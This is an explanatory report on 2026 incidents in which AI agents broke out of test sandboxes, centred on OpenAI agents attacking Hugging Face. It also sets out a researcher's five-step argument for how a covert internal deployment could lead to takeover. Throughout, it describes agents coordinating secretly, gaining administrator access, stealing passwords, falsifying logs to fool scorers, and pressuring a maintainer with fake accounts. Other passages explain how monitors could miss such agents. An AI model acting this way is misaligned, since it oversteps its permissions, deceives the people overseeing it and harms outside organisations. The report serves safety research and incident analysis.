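Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has argued in detail that this makes the company the most dangerous place for an AI system to escape control. OpenAI let her and two others into its offices for six days to study the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, and the three wrote the resulting report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). She published her own argument on 28 August 2026, expanded it on 30 August, and discussed it with Dwarkesh Patel in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*.

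### Why a system might stay

Cotra told Patel that the leading models are in "the best possible spot in the world for grabbing power". An agent inside the company would not have to copy or even access the weights. With the kind of login an employee has, it could start more agents, which would run on the company's own servers. It could also bring in each new model as the company finished it, which Cotra says now happens every few weeks, whereas an escaped model would fall behind. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hold most of the world's computing power from 2028, so a model that left either company would lose access to a large part of it.

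An internal deployment therefore skips three of the five steps to a full escape: copying the weights, obtaining computers and paying for them. The agent still has to get out of its sandbox. After that, it survives only while the owner of its machines does not notice it, because it has not spread across machines with many owners as an escaped system would. Cotra imagines a group of 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 rogue agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the one test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a hundred more would have added less than 1% to the total.

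Agents could do this without wanting freedom. The July agents each had a task and a limited budget for working on it, and they could not create more agents. Cotra thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to create more, it would have told the others. They would then probably have started a new group whose only job was to help the first group cheat on its tests. That group would have had no budget limit, and no person would have known it existed.

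### From a foothold to a takeover

Cotra's argument has five steps:

1. Agents set up a covert deployment inside the company and keep it running.
2. They compromise the systems that are supposed to detect it.
3. They draw in newer models, either by giving them instructions or by tampering with their training data.
4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI systems, and the rogue group gradually gains control of the company's operations and of the next models.
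5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which lets the group seize power outside the company too.

Her forecast covers only the first step. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as writing that the most advanced agents would "likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", which means by late February 2027. She predicted only that agents would be able to start a deployment by then, not that they would try to or that they would take over. METR had already judged in early 2026 that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. Her forecast adds that the deployment would be covert and would last.

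Cotra told Patel that agents might already be capable of this, and that if not, they probably would be within six months "unless there's a dramatic improvement in the security posture". The forecast therefore depends partly on how fast companies improve their defences. It will also be hard to check, because if nobody has found a covert deployment by March, agents may be unable to establish one, may not have tried, or may have succeeded without being detected. A company could get a better answer by letting outside testers set agents the task under controlled conditions.

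### Which steps have evidence behind them

The first step has the most evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of machines managed together, on 19 July. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Six days earlier, agents had given themselves administrator rights over a shared software store without OpenAI noticing. After the alarm on 19 July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test runs, and the agents gained much of their access in that time.

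But administrator control of some machines is not yet a rogue deployment. The cluster supported the virtual machines that run agents' commands, and commenters on *…but have the weights left the server?* pointed out that the models normally run elsewhere. Cotra says she doesn't know what the cluster would have allowed the agents to do. The agents were so conspicuous that OpenAI shut them down soon afterwards.

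There is less evidence that agents could defeat monitoring. Some July agents falsified records of the commands they had run to fool the software they thought would grade their work. Cotra says at least 96 of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied contained such false entries. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records.

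The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. Cotra saw no sign that it had misled them, but says their method would not have been reliable if it had. This matters for the later steps because a company that uses AI systems to monitor other AI systems may not be able to tell whether a monitor is making careless mistakes or deliberately working against it.

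However, OpenAI ran these tests without its best monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that monitors could have caught the July agents, but weaker evidence about agents that are trying to hide, because the July agents barely thought about people at all. Cotra considers this inattention to people the most comforting fact in the affair, but doubts that it will last. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer because they had read a paper that described one. She thinks they might have put the same effort into fooling people if the paper had said that people checked the results.

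The third step, drawing in newer models, has partly happened without anyone planning it. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different model from the earlier agents and used keys those agents had left behind. OpenAI found that agents often accepted goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, so a rogue group could not count on every newcomer to cooperate. OpenAI describes no attempt to tamper with a later model's training to make it loyal, so that part of the step is extrapolation.

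The last two steps are, too. AI companies are handing work to their models, but that doesn't mean a hidden group would end up in charge of it. The group would have to stay hidden through months or years of security reviews, rebuilt servers and new models. When OpenAI rebuilt its software store in early July, it accidentally wiped out the agents' message board, but the agents had a new one within days. This suggests that ordinary maintenance would disrupt a rogue group but might not get rid of it.

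Patel thinks AI systems may not take over most AI research until the 2030s, which would give people longer to notice that something was wrong. Cotra accepts this but replies that a rogue group could wait.

### What happened after 12 July

Patel has gone further than Cotra about what may already have happened. In a post that Platformer quotes, he wrote that the public evidence is consistent with the agents having set up persistent rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July, or having copied out their own weights. He doubts that they did, because "we'd see the fires from space by now".

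He is right that the evidence doesn't exclude it, but that is partly because there is so little evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster came later, and there is still no independent account of it, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

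Patel argues that because the agents built a "self-respawning fleet" on Hugging Face's machines, they could have done the same at OpenAI. The comparison is weak because the programs on Hugging Face's machines carried out the agents' commands while the model stayed at OpenAI, and the attack faded when most of the agents suddenly stopped on 12 July. To run a rogue deployment, the agents would have needed a lasting source of replies from the model, and nobody has shown that they had one. Patel doubts that a rogue deployment happened because there was no visible damage, but this reason is also weak, since a successful covert deployment would not cause any.

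OpenAI's published statements do not settle the matter. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. Its technical report neither confirms nor rules out a rogue deployment or stolen weights. Both came out before Patel's post, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has answered him since.

The clean-up is better evidence against his scenario. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster from scratch and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It then stopped all use of the model that had driven the attack and locked away the weights. A surviving deployment would have to be elsewhere in the company's systems and would probably have to run on another model. That seems unlikely, but an outside investigation of the days after 13 July would provide much better evidence.

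### The "halfway" measure

Cotra's most quoted line is that the July incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. She meant a takeover that begins with the AI company itself, and she was measuring from the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier. In a reward hack, a model scores well in a way the task's designers did not intend. In a typical one from early 2026, a single agent edited the tests its code was supposed to pass. In the July incident, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to deceive a scorer. Cotra thinks another jump of that size could motivate agents to try very hard to maintain a secret deployment.

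Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* also criticizes the word "rogue", and readers told Patel that he was treating software as human. Patel answered that people could call it code if they liked, but that this code had taken control of a cluster at OpenAI. His reply rebuts the charge of anthropomorphism but does not support the 50% figure.

The figure itself has no scale. Cotra compares incidents by how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their goals were and how much they deceived. These criteria describe what agents are inclined to do, but taking over a company also depends on what they can do and how well the company defends itself. The second half of the way to a takeover could be far harder than the first. The line is best read as an experienced investigator's impression of how quickly things had worsened.

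The conditions in July were also unusual because the agents lacked OpenAI's standard ChatGPT set-up. OpenAI later found that this set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same test. This finding is reassuring about the products customers use, but less so about Cotra's scenario, which would begin in a research environment where such safeguards may be missing.

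OpenAI has since tightened that environment. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In August it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Whether these changes amount to the "dramatic improvement" in Cotra's condition depends on how well they work against an agent that is trying to avoid notice.

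### What checks by cloud companies would miss

A cloud company can check a new customer's identity and payment details, and can refuse to rent large numbers of GPUs to a stranger. These measures would not catch a rogue internal deployment, because it never signs up as a customer. The cluster that agents took over on 19 July was on a public cloud service, under OpenAI's account. The agents also created new connections there that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. The cloud company presumably took this for activity by a large, reliable client.

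Only the AI company can notice a rogue model running inside it, and to do so it must know which copies of its models are running and who started each one. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July they found another version from that family still in light use. Nothing suggests that agents had started it, but the company overlooked it for six days and could overlook a rogue model in the same way.

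Outsiders might never hear of such a case. Cotra notes that no authority requires AI companies to track and report these incidents. Patel thinks the public knows about the July incident only because the agents attacked another company. OpenAI's own alarm went off before anyone there had connected the activity to Hugging Face, so the company would probably have discovered the intrusion anyway. But it would not have had to make it public.

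Cotra thinks rogue agents inside an AI company might also want a deployment outside it, running on copies of their own weights or on open-weight models instructed to help the group inside. Checks by cloud companies could still stop the outside deployment, but by then the AI company would already have lost control of the one inside.

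## How OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented break-out so far, and people on every side of the argument cite it. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August 2026. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their findings from six days in OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI's report covers April to late July, while the outside investigators studied little beyond the week of the attack, so OpenAI is the only source for much of the story.

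### The test

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so that it could decide which safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a specified security flaw and has to use that flaw to break in and bring back a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

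About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale. The two models are similar in size, but OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with long tasks and to collaborate with other agents.

OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Some of these tasks probably have no solution, since it isn't always clear in advance whether a flaw is serious enough to let an attacker in. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Because that is more than the 22% the models had never solved, either the estimate is too high or the models got some of their correct answers by routes that the test's creators did not intend.

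The unsolved tasks mattered because an agent with an impossible task may keep working until its budget runs out. OpenAI had given some agents budgets large enough to run for days, far larger than its customers can get, and these agents rarely gave up. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, and an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

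According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This weakens Higgins's argument that nobody had prohibited what the agents did, because attacking Hugging Face was another approach, even if nobody had forbidden it by name. The exact wording could still matter, but OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

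### From a missing file to an outage

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, without direct access to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them download packages from Artifactory, a commercial software store that it ran on its own network. The store could go online to fetch new packages, and all the agents shared it. An agent that could misuse the store might reach both the internet and the other agents.

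Agents were writing files to the store by 20 April, but the trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training new models. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start to 7 May. According to OpenAI, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet on 8 May using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. It tried to make the store fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

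On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing file of protein data, realised that agents elsewhere might have it. It left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. They used the password that OpenAI had given them all for downloading software, so the first message board required no hacking.

Agents began hacking two weeks later. On 26 May, they used information from the board and a flaw in the store to reach the internet. The same day, agents on an unrelated job found some Hugging Face users' access keys online and used them to set up a small relay program on the site. That program is the earliest case in OpenAI's timeline of agents running their own software on another company's computers, though OpenAI found no link between it and the July attack.

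The team that noticed the message board in late May missed a chance to act, and other staff missed another in June. On 26 June agents gave themselves administrator rights over the store. The next day a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious network activity. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network, and advised that the test did not need to stop. This was arguably the worse failure, because responding to such alarms was their job and they understood much of what was happening.

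The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created. They took the store offline, removed the shared password, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. This also wiped the message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or see why it mattered. What their colleagues had learned on 27 June had evidently not reached them. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

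### The attack

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. They had a new message board by that afternoon. At about 11 that night, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a second board by asking for ideas, and this became the main one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Part of the research model's training took place while the original board existed, which may be why its agents replaced that board so quickly. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become much more common during one of that model's training runs.

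About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, joined the attack on Hugging Face. The great majority of agents that knew about the attack joined it. Of the 533 active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% took part. Finding the board therefore seems to have made agents much more likely to join. But most of the agents that found it were stuck on impossible tasks, so they may already have been more willing to break rules.

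The agents divided up the work. One with an especially large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. After one of them accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. They also got in each other's way. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent could not have, but found it hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful rather than distracting.

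On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out cloud computers. The application did not require a password, and it gave them a more convenient connection to the internet than the store did. Modal says the break-in did not affect its own platform. The agents also found a leaked password for an account at a storage service and used the account to keep files outside OpenAI.

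The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access keys in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, agents used these keys and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's software to make one of its servers reveal internal passwords. About eleven and a half hours later, they were running their own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access to several clusters.

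By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took passwords for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. They did this mainly to find out how an automated scorer would mark their work on the test.

The attack began to fade at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but do not know what it was. OpenAI can't have done it deliberately in response to the attack, because it did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face for another eight days. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

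### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Agents were still active inside OpenAI at that point. They had regained administrator rights over the software store on 13 July, and a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board. Shortly after midday on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of the store's login system. Agents then took over the research cluster that afternoon, before staff began stopping the tests.

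Staff did not at first suspect a link with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among the files that agents had kept at the storage service, and they contacted the company so that it could replace the passwords. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in at its servers. It had also found the name of OpenAI's software store in its records of the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, ten days after its agents had entered Hugging Face's servers.

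OpenAI could have found out much sooner what its agents were doing if it had turned on its monitors of written reasoning. It already used these monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. OpenAI estimates that the August version of the monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, about nine days before the alarm it acted on.

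The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But by then OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse. An early alarm also helps only if people respond properly. OpenAI let the tests continue after the alarm on 27 June, and restarted them two days after the alarm on 5 July.

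### How close this came to a full escape

The agents clearly met the first of the five requirements for a full escape. They left their sandboxes more than once and reached both the internet and OpenAI's internal network.

There is no sign that the agents had model weights to run elsewhere. OpenAI does not report that they copied its own weights or tried to install an open-weight model on an outside machine. It says the incident did not affect customer data or the operation of its products, but it gives no similar assurance about the weights. OpenAI afterwards locked away the research model's weights, which was a sensible precaution whether or not agents had accessed them.

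Better evidence comes from a check that Wijk and colleagues made to see whether OpenAI had given them a nearly complete set of transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent behind each one. They found the exact action that produced 93 and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one. The transcripts come from agents that OpenAI was running in its own tests, so nearly every agent on the board must have been running there too. If copies of the model had been posting from outside machines, far more of the messages would presumably have had no author in OpenAI's records.

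The check could not have detected a copy that stayed off the board, or one that agents set up after 13 July. The investigators also used an AI model to search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including deceiving people and tampering with messages, but copying weights or setting up a model elsewhere was not among them. The investigators would probably have noticed a large joint effort to do so anyway, because they mapped what hundreds of agents were working on. They could more easily have missed an attempt by one agent.

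The agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers and start new programs in some of its clusters, and they fully controlled the hijacked application at Modal. But the 41 servers were for processing datasets, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe any search for GPUs. The agents used these machines to relay internet traffic, move files and run small programs that regularly checked for new instructions. The models that wrote those instructions were still running at OpenAI, so this was a break-out. Without new instructions from the models, a program left behind on one of those servers would have been ordinary malware.

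Neither account mentions agents renting or paying for a computer. The cloud passwords they stole might have let them start machines at somebody else's expense, depending on what each password allowed. Some agents tried the much simpler task of opening an account at Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had seen no evidence that any succeeded. Hugging Face sometimes rejected agents as bots because they were connecting from one of OpenAI's servers.

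The evidence on survival is mixed. Inside OpenAI, the agents recovered quickly after the software store was rebuilt, and later agents could reuse keys left by earlier ones. Outside OpenAI, they put up little resistance. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, one of the remaining agents assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. This is weak evidence of how a system trying to survive would behave, because these agents were trying to pass a test and their main coordinators had already gone.

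OpenAI's clean-up on 20 July covered everything it knew about. Staff shut down six sets of programs agents had started on the cluster and disabled 311 sections of the software store agents had used for messages. They also began removing the files agents had left at the storage service and wiped the machines they knew agents had taken over. OpenAI does not describe a search for leftover programs on other companies' machines.

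### What the investigators could not check

The outside investigation was unusually open for the industry, but it could not determine whether a full escape had begun. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. This left out the training in which the agents had learned to communicate and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. The agreement also excluded questions about how far the agents had penetrated, how well the safeguards had worked and whether the clean-up was adequate.

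The six days were spread over three visits, though OpenAI had originally planned only one. By the end of the first visit the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third visit OpenAI gave them roughly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This brought their coverage to more than 90% of the activity on the board. They did not learn about the falsified records until then. OpenAI deserves credit for handing over more data than it first offered. But the investigators' account changed substantially with each visit, so further access might well have changed it again.

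Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for data. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

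The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models, by their estimate. They also knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), far more than three people could read in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only samples of it. Sol left a lot of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the agents' point of view. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, Sol's summary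 did not make clear that this was deceptive.

Some of the headline figures are therefore more reliable than others. A simple text search for use of the main board found 1,196 transcripts, which supports the figure of about 1,200 agents. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing, and some of those agents may have taken part only briefly. Even if Sol was wrong about one or two hundred of them, the attack would still have involved hundreds of agents.

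### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed the software store from the environment where its agents run code. It now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI says it had tested the old sandbox too. It assumes that agents will find more unknown flaws, so it designed the new system to try to prevent them from escaping through a single flaw.

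OpenAI's new rules for alarms address the mistake of 27 June. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alarms reach someone at any hour. It then expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody responded.

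OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents. It could also try to remove impossible tasks, but it says its training runs are so large that it is difficult to ensure every task can be solved as intended. Future agents will probably face impossible tasks too, so it matters a good deal whether they have learned to stop.

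These measures have slowed OpenAI's model development. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of the next one, Astra. In August many of the measures were still incomplete, including the automatic shutdown and the rules on which kinds of misbehaviour staff must report to their superiors. OpenAI also said that it was tightening access to its models' weights, the change most relevant to a full escape, but it gave few details.

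## Whether other break-outs show the same pattern

The July agents escaped by defeating barriers that OpenAI expected to hold. In most other cases companies have disclosed, the agents used a connection that was already open. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people lump these failures together.

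An agent that breaks a working barrier has shown that it can escape a system built to contain it. If it only finds an open connection, it hasn't shown that ability, but its next actions can still show whether it stops when it reaches somebody else's computers.

### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth, which its first search had missed. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs.

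All four began as capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent has to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access. But Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other and left a connection open, so none of the agents had to break a barrier to get online.

Anthropic is most worried about the run by Claude Mythos 5. The agent read that someone at the fictional target company would regularly install a software package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package with that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Registering required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The agent tried and failed to find money for a number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Its package was online for about an hour,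 and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new packages to inspect them. One firm's system leaked login details, and the agent used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the run timed out while the agent was preparing another.

The agent wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack, but then decided that the internet was simulated. In July Anthropic largely accepted that the agent believed this, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

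By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident the agent had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might be real, but went ahead about as often. Telling the model outright that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

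Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In four runs it failed to find the hidden data on its intended target and attacked a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' records and deleted an account, and it stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. When Anthropic replayed this run, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

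An unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine and convinced itself that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Believing this, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking. In July Anthropic cited this as a sign that newer models might behave better. But when its researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the name, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they told it that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

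The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into a stranger's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent used up its budget.

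Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident and about three to discover the earliest of the others, which happened in April. The two victims it could reach in July had not noticed anything. It has since searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The search was reassuringly wide and found all four known incidents again. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have led one of Anthropic's new monitors to conclude that the PyPI attack was only a simulation, so an AI reviewer can miss a serious case.

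There is some evidence that Anthropic's models rarely break barriers that are in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a search of recent tests inside the company's own sandboxes found models using various configuration mistakes, but none breaking through a sandbox to reach outside systems.

Meta has disclosed a similar accident. According to Scientific American, a testing error gave one of its models internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw at another company. The description doesn't include how the model interpreted its surroundings or what stopped it.

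The evidence of a break-out is even weaker for the Chinese developer Moonshot. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists Moonshot among four companies whose models escaped from tests, but doesn't describe what its model did. The entry also counts Anthropic's models as escapes, although their connection was open, so its wording is not evidence that Moonshot's model broke through a barrier.

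### A connection left open on purpose

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access in its hacking tests and switched off the developers' safety filters. Some agents went well beyond the test, though none broke out of a sandbox.

In the most severe case, AISI (2026) says, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The agent had first researched the people who ran the project. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under another identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI had no monitoring designed for these tests, but its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and AISI declared a security incident. It found no evidence that anyone had been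 harmed.

The agent knew it had internet access because AISI had provided it. Its deception suggests that it thought the maintainer could be fooled, though it may not have thought the maintainer was a real person. In Anthropic's test, the same model had treated real security scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

Scientific American reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in ten of 122 runs with seven models. (*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gives 17 actions.) Nine of the ten runs were by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That was about one in five of its 43 runs. The other six models together acted outside the scope in one of 79 runs. The tendency therefore varied greatly between models, even when all of them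 had the same opportunity.

### Workarounds on ordinary tasks

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." This is a fair objection to drawing large conclusions from hacking tests, but it applies less well when agents had more ordinary work to do.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several ways Claude overstepped on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and obtained data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages for it. The restrictions it worked around were much weaker barriers than a sealed sandbox. Anthropic considers the cases far less serious than its earlier ones and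 says they had minimal impact.

The best-known case in that review involved no barrier. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, it sent Philadelphia police a made-up sighting in an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions forbade logging in or entering personal data but "did not rule out form submissions". The agent's short message doesn't show whether it thought anyone would read the tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests.

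OpenAI's agents used similar workarounds on a larger scale. In September the Australian government began investigating their access to its health portals, including one for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Majid and colleagues at the firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours reconstructing the agents' activity from public traces. They conclude in *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) that the agents were probably researching public health and other data, possibly for a test. When the agents had trouble getting the data, they used outside web services to get around their sandbox's limits and gain full web access. They got into staging environments, where developers try out changes to a website, and probed other sites, including that of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

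The sandbox in this case had limits, and the agents got past them. Their activity ran from March to September. Public traces do not include the agents' reasoning, so it is harder to tell what they understood or what ended the activity. Some of their methods also erased records or made them inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents reached sensitive data.

IST describes a smaller case at OpenAI in which both the barrier and the instructions are clearer. An internal model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could propose a change to public code on GitHub. This is close to the evidence needed to answer Higgins's argument that nobody had prohibited what OpenAI's agents did.

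### Rebuilding the incidents

A company can blame the wrong cause when it explains its own incident. In November, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) presented ROGUE-AI, a system for testing such explanations, in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They collected 253 reported incidents involving AI agents and used AI models to rebuild 96 of them offline, in 108 versions. Nearly every version has a control that leaves out the hazard named as the cause in the original report.

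In one example from 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt version, an agent has to fix a bug, and running the usual tests wipes the live data because both use the same database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. A program checks afterwards whether the data survived, so the result does not depend on the agent's report.

Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the controls. At least one of the five caused it in 57 of the 108 versions. Wang and colleagues' headline figure is 89%, but that includes versions in which only older or weaker models caused the harm, and others that the researchers had to repair first.

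Most of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the real world had mundane causes. Sixty-two involved no attacker, and only ten were containment breaches. Agents most often acted on the wrong file, database or account, or took a drastic step without being required to confirm it. By contrast, the researchers attribute 21 of the 30 incidents in AI companies' own tests to "goal overreach", meaning that an agent left the scope of its task. When they rebuilt cases of this kind, the five models repeated the harm in 21% to 45% of sessions.

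In the version based on the Australian case, the models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted part of a health portal in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 controls. This makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to something peculiar to OpenAI's agents. But Wang and colleagues filled gaps in the public reports with neutral defaults, so they tested the reported cause rather than OpenAI's actual set-up.

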